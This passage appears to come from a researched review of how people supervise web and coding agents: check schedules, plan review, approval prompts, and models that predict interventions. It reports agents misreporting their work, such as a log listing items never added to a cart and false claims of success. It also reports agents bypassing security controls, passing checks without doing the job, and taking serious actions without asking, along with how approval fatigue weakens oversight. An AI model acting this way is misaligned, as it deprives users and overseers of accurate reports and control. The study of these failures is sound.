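| 1 and 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 only | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| None yet | After step 2 | 7.51 |

The person should therefore check after step 2, once the agent has done its two least reliable steps, and again at the end. The row for step 1 matters only if the first check reveals an error in step 2. The agent then redoes step 2, and the person checks again after step 3.

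This schedule takes 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. These figures exclude the first run through the five steps, which takes five units in every case. Including it brings the totals to 12.5, 14.0 and 14.7.

### Better agents and longer runs

The best schedule depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In the 16-step simulation, the model puts a check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70% or fewer of its steps right. At 99%, the model keeps only the check at the end.

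When errors are rare, a rough formula gives the spacing. Let q be the chance of an error at each step and L the number of steps between checks. An error occurs in about qL of the intervals, and on average the person inspects about half the interval and the agent redoes the other half. The cost per step is therefore about c/L + qL(d + r)/2, which is lowest when:

L = √(2c / (q(d + r)))

An agent that completes 97% of ten-step tasks gets about 99.7% of its steps right. With the simulation's times, including 10 seconds for a check, the formula puts checks more than 20 steps apart, so a short task needs only the final check. But for an agent that correctly completes 55% of 100-step tasks, the best spacing is about 16 steps. As agents improve, checking partway through is useful mostly on long runs.

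This calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly across the steps, which fits slips better than misreadings. An agent can misread a request before it clicks anything, and if it has understood the request correctly, the later steps may be quite safe. This favours a check soon after the start, as soon as the person can see how the agent has understood the task, with fewer checks later.

The model can handle this by using lower success rates for the early steps. Zhou and colleagues also suggest updating the rates as the person checks more work. For example, the system could begin as if it had seen nine successes and one failure, for an estimate of 90%. After ten more successes, the estimate would be 19 out of 20, or 95%, and the checks would move further apart. This relies on the person noticing errors, because an overlooked error counts as a success and delays the next check.

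### The experiment with 48 people

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent. The agent filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 and played the cooking game Overcooked in 16. Each person supervised each task twice with different content, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The errors came from real failures, such as an agent not replacing an item that was out of stock.

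The model's schedule cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9. The reduction was 17% on shopping, 16% on Overcooked and 7% on image editing. People finished about 29% faster when the error came early and 2% faster when it came in the middle, but 4.5% slower when it came late. Afterward, 39 of the 48 people (81%) said they preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred a single check at the end.

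The size of the saving depends partly on how the researchers set up the runs. They put an error in every run in the main comparison and gave each person one extra error-free run so that people wouldn't always expect an error. But the success rates they gave the model imply that about a third of runs should have no error, and in those runs extra checks only take up time. If the checks made error-free runs about 5% slower, as they did runs with late errors, the average saving would fall to roughly 7%.

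Participants also compared only two schedules. They never tried checking every step or stopping the agent whenever they liked, so the 81% shows that people prefer some checks along the way to none. In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than randomly placed checks at the best rate, so getting the number of checks about right seems to matter more than placing each one exactly.

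### Time spent waiting

People spent most of the experiment waiting for the agent. Of an average 247 seconds, the agent's work took 196, and the person spent 54 confirming and diagnosing. The model weights a second of waiting the same as a second of checking. That is fair if the person sits and watches, but someone who does other work during a 40-minute run loses much less time when the agent has to redo a few steps.

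If waiting had no downside, r would be zero, and the rough formula would put the checks about twice as far apart. Each check would also disrupt the person more, because they would have to leave their other work and remember what the agent was doing.

The model accounts only for time, but booking the wrong flight can cost money and a deleted file may be impossible to recover. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding these losses to the model and requiring a check before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's success rate.

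### When nothing is clearly wrong

The formula also assumes that an error spoils every later step until the person corrects it. But the ReInBench recordings showed that agents repair many of their own errors, so a check right after an error may interrupt an agent that was about to fix it. In the preliminary study, some people playing Overcooked missed the first error because they expected the agent to fix it later.

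A more basic assumption is that each step is either right or wrong. In the preliminary study's hotel task, an agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and participants had trouble deciding whether that was an error. The main experiment included only clear errors, so its results provide very little evidence about matters of taste.

For the orange shoes, pₖ can't come from a benchmark, because no benchmark measures whether this buyer minds orange. pₖ could instead be the chance that this buyer will accept the pair, but estimating that requires knowing the buyer. That chance also depends on what else the buyer has seen. A buyer may approve the orange pair after step 4, then see a black pair at step 6 and change their mind. The model treats approved steps as settled, so the schedule doesn't account for such a change.

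A check can help even an undecided buyer by showing them some options. The best time for it is when the agent has found a few good ones but hasn't yet put work into any of them. A schedule based on error rates would put a check at that moment only by chance.

### Editing the plan and approving actions

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that gives the person a written plan to check before it opens any websites. The person can edit the steps, ask for changes in a message or accept the plan. Once the run starts, they can also pause it and take over the browser.

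During the run, an "action guard" looks at each action before the agent carries it out. Developers have put every type of action into one of three groups:

- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file. The person has to approve it.
- Never irreversible, such as scrolling. The action goes ahead.
- Possibly irreversible, such as clicking a button. A language model decides whether to ask the person.

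Twelve people tried the prototype for an hour, running three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Seven of them edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. This suggests that a plan can remind people of some preferences they didn't think to put in the request. Participants also pointed out that nobody can foresee every decision at the start, and ten changed the plan during a run, with mixed success.

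A plan also shows only what the agent wrote in it. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had two steps. A plan to "search for running shoes" and "add a suitable pair to the cart" would look fine to the buyer whether or not the agent had understood the price limit.

A separate test with simulated users gives some idea of what human help could add. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research and reasoning tasks, Magentic-UI's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when the simulated user had a human-written solution plan for each question. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks, but the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so the gain doesn't measure the value of reviewing a plan. The test also used GPT-4o, which is now well out of date.

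### What products stop for

Many web agents from 2025 have disappeared. OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent, which is no longer available either, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date its Atlas browser would stop working. OpenAI now offers a remote browser in ChatGPT Work, described in *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, and a separate browser inside its desktop app.

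Microsoft has replaced Magentic-UI with MagenticLite. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* explains that the new system still stops for approval at "critical points", but that its browsing model no longer lets these stops block useful work such as filling in forms. MagenticLite also plans as it goes, so the person has less to review at the start.

Auto browse, Google's agent in Chrome, shows a plan first. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users to check that Gemini has understood the request before they press the start button. In Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, the older side panel can show a plan for approval, but the newer one doesn't, and by default it approves most actions automatically, according to the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

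| Agent | Before it starts | What it stops for | What it leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser | May ask for access to a website | Bookings, payments and other commitments or actions that are hard to reverse | Signing in, and steps where it gets stuck |
| Gemini in Chrome | Shows a plan | Messages, web forms, calendar events and changes to the user's data | Final payments, accepting terms and creating accounts |
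| Claude in Chrome (default mode) | May ask a question or two | Sensitive information, authorisations and some actions that its safety check blocks | Purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions |
| MagenticLite | Plans as it goes | Critical points such as payments and logins | Anything the user chooses to take over |

These rules can change without a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the model gets its confirmation policy from instructions given at the start, and that developers can add their own. The same model may therefore stop before submitting a form in one product but submit it without asking in another.

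### Misreadings that look harmless

Apart from the plan review, nearly all these stops depend on the harm an action could cause. The agent asks before making a payment, sending a message or deleting something, but it doesn't stop before searching for hotels on the wrong dates, because that harms nobody and is easy to undo.

People in the Magentic-UI study caught several misreadings of this kind. The agent took Monday's prices when the user had asked for a weekend day. It looked for hotels on a blog instead of a booking site. In another run, it assumed that the user didn't live in Washington state and so looked up the wrong aquarium prices. All of these errors happened while the agent was reading pages, which is unlikely to trigger a guard against irreversible actions. The participants found the errors by watching or by reviewing the work, and four of them wanted to change an earlier step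 and rerun the task from there, which closely resembles the correct-and-redo cycle in the scheduling model.

Half of the participants in the same study thought the agent needn't ask before adding something to a cart, because the risk was low. They were right about the risk, but the cart is also where the buyer would first see the $140 pair or the orange one. Stopping there could therefore help catch a misreading, even if it seems unnecessary for safety.

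A stop before payment comes late, and the page may not show what went wrong. A checkout page would show the $140 price, but not that the agent had compared only men's shoes or missed a cheaper ticket for residents. *SEAM* (2026) found a similar limit when an agent checked its own work. The researchers replayed bookings up to the final review page and asked the agent whether to submit or stop. In the harmful tasks, a fact about the person made the booking a bad idea. Asking this reduced harmful bookings by 5 to 12 percentage points overall, but by 17 to 27 points when that fact was on the page. People may do better because they know the facts about themselves, but they too can compare those facts only with what the page shows.

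Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a check that covers more than risk. A classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) compares each action with the original request and blocks any that don't match. This could in principle catch an agent that ignores a stated price limit. But Anthropic's reported results are for attacks hidden in web pages, so they don't show how often the classifier catches ordinary misreadings. The classifier also can't compare an action with a shoe size or colour that the buyer never mentioned.

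Other systems stop when the agent seems to be in trouble. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) describes an assistant that pauses another agent after repeated tool failures, stalled progress or an unclear observation, and before risky actions or low-confidence answers. Pausing at these points should catch many mistakes, but an agent that mistakenly searches for men's shoes with confidence would show none of these signs.

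OpenAI has tried to have the model judge what matters. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, and may therefore stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption. This approach is closer to Horvitz's rule than a fixed list of risky actions is, but it works only if the agent notices that it is making an assumption.

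Blind computer users in *Are We There Yet?* (2026) wanted agents to confirm their assumptions whenever a task was ambiguous or hard to verify, as well as before risky actions. In the shoe buyer's case, the agent might usefully stop to list its assumptions: women's shoes, size 7 from an old order, $100 before delivery, any colour. The buyer could correct any of these in a few seconds without reading through the agent's steps. The list would still miss any assumption the agent hadn't identified, so it would work best next to a picture of the shoes.

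## What people miss when they check an agent's work

Checking an agent's work helps only if the person notices what is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that shows its plan before it starts. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

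### What each part of the record leaves out

Magentic-UI shows the person a list of the agent's steps, summaries of groups of steps, screenshots and a final answer. In the first study, which seems to be the trial Mozannar and colleagues described, people used these to supervise three tasks at once. The person and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the collection of tuna recipes in five of ten, and the cost of aquarium passes in ten of twelve.

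The final answer leaves out most of the guesses behind it. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three people noticed, and none of them worked out the right figure.

The step list records what the agent did, so it is a poor guide to what the agent skipped. Most of the incorrect recipe lists were wrong because the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetizer section. The aquarium's site shows prices for Washington residents only after the visitor ticks a box, which the agent didn't do. Two people realised it had assumed they lived outside Washington, one because the agent brought it up and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. On a children's museum's site, which lists every price on one page, the agent consistently assumed that users lived in Washington. The assumption seems to have depended on the page's layout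 rather than on the user.

The step list can also be false. One person added garlic puffs and fries to their pizza order. The log listed three items as added, and the person believed it, but the cart contained only two. The simulated users in PersonaCUABench also believed many false reports of success.

A screenshot of the cart would have exposed that error, but a screenshot shows only part of a page at one moment. Magentic-UI sometimes captured a page before it had loaded, or relied on text below the part the screenshot showed. When several screenshots supported one claim, people often didn't open them all.

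Summaries are quicker to read, but they can include a sensible plan and omit the step that went wrong. The second study tested three kinds of summary on finished runs: a flowchart of the main actions, a short explanation with links to screenshots, and a specification that listed the task's requirements, which of them the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
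|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each kind of summary had its own three tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. The percentages for wrong answers are based on 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This was most common with the flowchart, because it showed little beyond the agent's overall route. But an agent can visit the right websites in a sensible order and still apply one condition incorrectly.

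### Faster and surer, but no better at finding errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that linked the specification to the full list of steps. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the original display and four with the new one. Two of the answers in each set of four were wrong.

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which is a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages also make it possible to work out where those two came from:

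| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display didn't help people catch any more errors. The whole gain came from two correct answers that people rejected with the original display but accepted with the new one.

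The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and that doubt might have led them to look again. The difference disappeared with the new display. However, people accepted only 11 wrong answers under each display, so this change could be due to chance, as could the time saving.

The ticks probably contributed to the false confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account of the run, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. People also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

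The study may understate how useful the list of assumptions is. Three participants disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them if the task had been their own, but the tasks had fixed answers, so their preferences couldn't affect the score. A shoe buyer could catch the misreading just by seeing "men's shoes" in the list. Many participants also redid the task in their own browser, which could have hidden an advantage the list gives people with less time.

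### Checks that could not have found the error

People can check carefully and still miss an error if they check the wrong thing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me*, using a Python coding agent rather than a web agent. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to have the agent write short functions. The code was correct in some tasks, while in others it had either an obvious fault that made a built-in test fail or a hidden fault that the test didn't detect. They warned participants in the instructions that passing the test didn't guarantee correct code.

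People fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In most of the others, they had done some checking beyond the required test:

| How far people got | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

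People fixed the other two faults without going through all these stages. The largest drop-off came early, because in 23 tasks people made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its code.

In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge might not have revealed the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, a buyer who checks that the total is under $100 still doesn't know whether the shoes are men's or women's.

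People's confidence was almost no help in telling whether they had missed a fault. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the fault. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide. Sixteen people fixed one hidden fault and missed another, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher in the task where they succeeded. They also spent longer on the tasks where they found the fault, but some of that time went on fixing it.

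An obvious failure may make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence.

After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of hidden faults, up from 28%. Although they did extra checks just as often as before, they targeted them better. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but telling people what they missed seems more promising than telling them to be careful.

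The researchers chose faults that would pass the test, and success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the 39% isn't a general detection rate. Checking a web agent's work also differs from checking code, because a programmer can run a new test in seconds, while a buyer may have to repeat part of the search.

### Failures that go unreported

In a laboratory, researchers can plant an error and count how many people find it, but users' own reports leave out the errors that nobody noticed. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, started with 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, many of them about coding agents. They found 6,623 reports of an agent carrying out a task in a way its user hadn't expected, and sorted these into 23 types of failure in seven groups.

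| Group | Share of reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time or money, or stopping early | 29.0% | Running in a loop without progress |
| Departing from instructions or a plan | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit condition |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | Claiming to have updated a file |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Taking a serious action without asking |
| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than it should |
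| Exposing information | 2.5% | Revealing customers' names |
| Passing a check without doing the job | 1.9% | Skipping the tests it was supposed to make pass |

These shares show what people post about, which may differ a lot from what happens most often. The researchers therefore also showed written examples of the failures to 73 experienced users of agents. Users tended to think that the types of failure they rated as more serious would also be harder to notice. Across the 23 types, the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The types rated as both serious and hard to notice included agents bypassing security controls and falsely reporting that they had done something.

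The ratings describe what people expect to notice, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type. People who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. That could mean experience teaches people what to look for, or that people who miss a failure don't know they have experienced it. Only 5 of 17 people had experienced an agent bypassing a security control, compared with 15 of 17 who had experienced one agreeing with them despite evidence that they were wrong. Security bypasses may be less common, or they may happen where users can't see them.

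People also forget failures they did notice. Before seeing examples of failures, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure of the kind the researchers meant, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 failure types. Nobody mentioned an agent that was too flattering or apologetic, but 13 of the 16 people who later rated that failure said they had experienced it. Studies that rely on unaided memory, such as *Atria Dawn*, may therefore miss many of the smaller problems that people correct.

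### Finding out why a run failed

People who know that a run has failed can still have trouble working out why. In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) gave six people recordings of failed web tasks, along with the plans the agent had followed. Each person examined three tasks and then edited the plans to help the agent succeed.

The participants, all daily users of language models, spent about five minutes per task looking for problems, or 15 minutes in total, and slightly longer writing guidance. Diagnosing a failure took much longer than the run itself, which averaged about a minute and a half. One participant pointed out that they could have done the task themselves in the time it took to write the instructions.

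People spotted missing filters and unfinished actions relatively easily. They were less certain when the agent chose something for no visible reason, or when a click did nothing and the website might have been at fault. Their edits raised the success rate by only about 5.4 percentage points, from 68.1%.

ReUseIt tries to automate some of this diagnosis. It runs a task and several variations of it, then adds checks at the points where the agent had trouble. For example, after the agent types a destination, a language model uses a screenshot to check that the field contains it. If a check fails, the agent retries the step up to three times. If it still fails, it shows the person where it got stuck, why, and which actions led to the problem.

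In a second study, seven of nine people said these messages helped them understand what the agent had done or where it had gone wrong. Five said the same of messages from an agent that had only a plan. The study measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether people diagnosed the problems correctly. With the automatic checks in place, guidance from people raised the success rate only slightly, from 86.5% to 87.0%.

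The system seems much better suited to slips than to misreadings, because it builds its checks from the agent's own messages about failed runs, such as a note that a button was inactive.

### Habit or sensible trust

Approval prompts are meant to have someone check an action before it happens, but people may stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests for single actions.

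That figure alone doesn't show whether they are paying attention. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, also points out that a record of approvals can't show whether reviewers checked the requests carefully or rubber-stamped them.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

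This is good evidence that many people weren't reading the requests, although the testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects. The company was also arguing for replacing most approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison agrees that constant approvals wear people out, but notes that the automatic check would still let 11% through.

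Not reading requests can also be sensible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review is rational when the harm from a missed defect feels remote. Suppose each request takes five seconds to read and one in a thousand is harmful. A person would then spend about 83 minutes reading for every harmful request they caught. That is worthwhile if the harmful request could delete a company's database, but not if it would take ten minutes to undo.

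Both explanations fit the fall from 17% to 5%. After 50 harmless requests, a person might stop reading out of boredom, or because they had reasonably concluded that the next one would be harmless too. Either way, they would miss the dangerous command.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single actions. They also have more to decide when they review a plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Plans may need changing more often than single actions do, but a 39% rejection rate is hard to explain if people approve whatever appears on the screen.

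In its earlier study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the agent for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people are actively monitoring the agent, letting it work and stepping in when necessary.

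That is plausible, but interruptions would probably rise anyway, because someone who no longer approves each action can't reject a bad one before it starts. The figures also don't show how many mistakes the agent made, so people who interrupted 9% of turns could have caught most of the errors or only a few.

Inattention can't explain every missed error, either. The people who judged Magentic-UI's answers knew they were looking for mistakes and spent nearly four minutes on each run, yet they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Reading an approval request carefully can reveal a command that is obviously dangerous, but a request to click on "men's running shoes" looks harmless unless the reader remembers that they wanted women's.

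## Predicting when a person will step in

People get tired of approving every action, and they miss errors when they check only the result. An agent could avoid both problems if it could predict when its user was about to object and paused only then. Guo and colleagues used the CowCorpus recordings to train models to predict those moments, then built the models into a new version of CowPilot called PlowPilot.

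### The prediction task

The model makes one prediction before each of the agent's actions. It receives the history of the run, including anything the person has done, along with the current page and a description of the action the agent proposes. It then outputs one of two answers: "ask the user" or "continue". Formally, it estimates the probability

p(yₜ = 1 | oₜ, âₜ, τₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is 1 if the person steps in at step t and 0 if they don't, oₜ is the current page, âₜ is the proposed action, and τₜ₋₁ is the history.

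Suppose the shoe buyer's agent is about to click on the orange pair. The correct answer is "ask the user" if the buyer stopped the click in the recording, and "continue" if the buyer let it go ahead, even if they regretted it later.

The researchers used 1,247 steps for training and 251 for testing. They left out the hands-off participants, who never stepped in. They also kept each run whole, so steps from the same run can't appear in both sets. But all the participants did the same ten tasks, so the training data may well include other people's attempts at the test tasks, or other runs by the same people. The results therefore can't show how well the models would do with new people and new tasks.

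Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, on these examples and the correct answers. They compared the tuned models with the untuned originals and with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received instructions but no extra training. They also scored two fixed policies, asking at every step and never asking.

### Accuracy, F1 and timing

Accuracy is the share of steps where the model gives the correct answer. People stepped in at 37 of the 251 test steps, so a model that never asks is right at the other 214 and has an accuracy of 85.3%. That model would still be useless, because it would miss all 37 steps where a person stepped in.

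The F1 score avoids this by combining two other measures. Precision is the share of the model's "ask" answers that came where the person did step in. Recall is the share of interventions that the model predicted. With precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that never predicts an intervention has an F1 of 0. One that always predicts an intervention catches every real one, but only 14.7% of its predictions are correct, so its F1 is 0.257.

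F1 treats a question one step early the same as a question ten steps early. Guo and colleagues therefore created the Perfect Timing Score (PTS):

PTS = σ(C − α Σ dᵢ²) / σ(1)

C is 1 if the model predicts an intervention at the step where the person stepped in, and 0 if it doesn't. Each dᵢ is the number of steps between an earlier false alarm and the intervention, and α, normally 0.2, sets the size of the penalty. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and dividing by σ(1) gives a perfect prediction a score of 1.

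Suppose the buyer steps in at step 6, and the model asks at steps 4 and 6. C is 1 and the false alarm is two steps early, so the value inside the brackets is 1 − 0.2 × 2² = 0.2. The score is σ(0.2)/σ(1) = 0.550/0.731, or about 0.75. Other predictions for the same run would score as follows:

| Steps where the model asks | Value in brackets | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1.00 |
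| 4 and 6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| None | 0 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.62 |
| 1 and 6 | −4 | 0.02 |

The third row doesn't match the published results, which give a PTS of 0 to the policy of never asking. Guo and colleagues must have used an extra rule for missed interventions, but they don't state one in the paper or its appendix. The untuned LLaVA found no interventions and still has a PTS of 0.017, so the obvious rule, scoring every missed intervention as zero, doesn't fit either.

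Both figures would fit a scoring rule that gives zero only when the model asks nothing up to and including the intervention. A single question asked one step early would score 0.62, which averages to 0.017 over 37 interventions. This is only a guess, but if it is correct, a model that asks at the wrong moment scores higher than one that doesn't ask at all.

The squared penalty is also questionable. A pointless question takes the buyer about the same few seconds whether it comes two steps early or five, but the score in the table falls from 0.75 to 0.02. The formula also ignores false alarms after the intervention and is undefined for runs without one. Guo and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 0.5 and found that the models' ranking stayed much the same, but that doesn't test the squaring or the treatment of misses.

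### What the models learned

Readers can use the published precision and recall to calculate how many times most of the models predicted that a person would step in and how often those predictions were right.

| Model | Times it asked | Correct | Accuracy | F1 | PTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 251 | 37 | 0.147 | 0.257 | 0.151 |
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 0.853 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 27B, untuned | 221 | 34 | 0.239 | 0.264 | 0.187 |
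| Gemma 27B, tuned | 16 | 8 | 0.853 | 0.302 | 0.303 |
| LLaVA 8B, untuned | unclear | 0 | 0.183 | 0.000 | 0.017 |
| LLaVA 8B, tuned | 17 | 8 | 0.817 | 0.296 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 8 | 0.741 | 0.198 | 0.147 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67 | 12 | 0.681 | 0.231 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 16 | 0.681 | 0.286 | 0.262 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 95 | 21 | 0.641 | 0.318 | 0.243 |

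Guo and colleagues' main result is a 61.4–63.4% improvement in prediction accuracy, measured in percentage points against each model's own untuned version. Gemma rose from 0.239 to 0.853, but a program that always outputs "continue" would also score 0.853. The untuned Gemma asked at almost every step, so tuning mostly taught it to ask less often. Its correct "continue" answers rose from 26 to 206, while its correct "ask" answers fell from 34 to 8.

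LLaVA's gain is even less informative. The untuned model answered "continue" at only 54 steps, 8 of which were interventions. It got no credit at the other 29 interventions, where "ask" would have been correct, so it must have given neither answer there. Part of the 63.4-point gain probably came from learning to answer in the required form.

The tuned Gemma still learned something about when people step in. Eight of its 16 questions came at steps where a person did intervene, while 16 steps picked at random would have included only two or three interventions. GPT-4o also found eight, but it raised 36 false alarms to Gemma's eight, a large difference for a user who hates being interrupted.

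The claim that the tuned models beat the much larger closed ones is weaker. If one of the tuned Gemma's eight correct questions had been wrong, its F1 would have dropped from 0.302 to 0.264, below Gemini's 0.286. Gemini scores higher than Gemma, at 0.318, when it gets two worked examples and can reason before it answers. Gemma leads Claude on timing by 0.303 to 0.293, but if that score is an average over the 37 interventions, a single one can move it by as much as 0.027.

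Guo and colleagues describe the closed models as overly conservative, but all three asked more often than people stepped in, mostly at the wrong moments. Allowing Claude to reason lowered its PTS from 0.293 to 0.164, which the researchers take as a sign that people intervene by intuition and that reasoning makes a model hesitate. But Claude's correct questions fell only from 12 to 10 and its false alarms from 55 to 49, which seems far too small a change to support a theory of how people decide.

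Two smaller experiments have similar problems. Giving Claude the record of the person's earlier actions raised its accuracy from 76.3% to 81.4%. The published scores fit a test of 59 steps (or a multiple of 59) in which Claude correctly predicted none of the interventions with or without the record, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. Claude was more accurate with both the screenshot and the accessibility tree than with either one alone, but its F1 was lower.

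All three closed models are now old, and no published test seems to cover newer ones, which may well do better. The highest score a model could reach is also unclear, because nobody has measured how well one person can predict another's interventions. CowCorpus would be a good dataset to start measuring this with, since 20 people did the same ten tasks.

### What the page doesn't show

Some interventions are probably easy to predict. In *SWE-chat*, programmers often interrupted a coding agent just as it moved from planning to execution, before it had changed any code. A fixed rule could stop an agent at that point without any training. Similar rules might make a web agent ask before adding something to the cart, or when it repeats an action that had no effect. Guo and colleagues didn't compare their models with such simple rules, so it is hard to tell whether the models learned anything more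 subtle.

*Toward Interactive Web Agents* (Sun and Kok, 2025) proposes another way for an agent to decide whether to continue or stop. Its system, Web2HMM, uses a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a sequence of visible events. The state is either "auto", when the agent acts with confidence, or "pause", when it should seek the user's input. Sun and Kok tried the system on simulated hotel bookings and have not tested it against real users' behavior.

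Other causes of an intervention can't be seen on the page. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) examines people and agents working at the same time in a shared creative workspace. People who needed full concentration for their own work left the agent alone. Those whose work was about as important as the agent's stayed available to watch and step in. The agent's unfinished work gave some people new ideas. Others stopped the agent because they didn't know how to correct it.

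The same buyer might therefore stop the agent from clicking the orange pair on a quiet evening but miss the click during a phone call. The history and page would be identical, so a model given only these would have to make the same prediction both times. CowCorpus avoids much of this variation because participants had agreed to sit and watch, which makes the prediction task cleaner but less like ordinary use.

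### A model for each style

Guo and colleagues also tried to adapt the predictions to different kinds of user. They further trained the tuned LLaVA on three of the four styles, producing separate versions for takeover, hands-on and collaborative users.

Each version generally had the best timing score on its own group, except that the hands-on version did better on the takeover group. The researchers attribute this to the takeover group having too little data, with 11 interventions in 131 steps, and suggest that a model trained on people who step in often may work better for people who rarely do.

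That may be true, but the tests must have been very small. If the researchers split each group in the same proportion as the whole dataset, the takeover test contained about two interventions and the hands-on test about six, so one lucky guess could decide which version scored best. The collaborative group also supplied roughly two-thirds or more of all the steps, so the "general" model is already mostly a model of collaborative users.

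The researchers worked out each person's style from up to 20 recorded runs. A new user has none, so the agent would have to start with the general version or ask how closely the person wants to supervise.

### The PlowPilot study

PlowPilot uses the same agent as CowPilot but prompts the person only when the model predicts that they are likely to step in, instead of leaving them to watch every step.

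The researchers invited all 20 original participants to try PlowPilot, and four came back. They also recruited 12 people who had used neither system. All 16 followed the earlier procedure, then rated six statements on a seven-point scale, such as whether the agent's behaviour matched their preferences and whether they had felt in control. Averaged over the six statements, PlowPilot's ratings were 36.8% better than CowPilot's earlier ratings. (The paper's abstract gives 26.5%, probably a figure from before the 12 newcomers joined.) The average rating for whether they had finished faster than they would have alone was 5.25, up from an almost neutral 4.05.

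On a scale like this, 36.8% is about a point and a half if the starting score is 4. People evidently liked using PlowPilot, which doesn't interrupt them most of the time.

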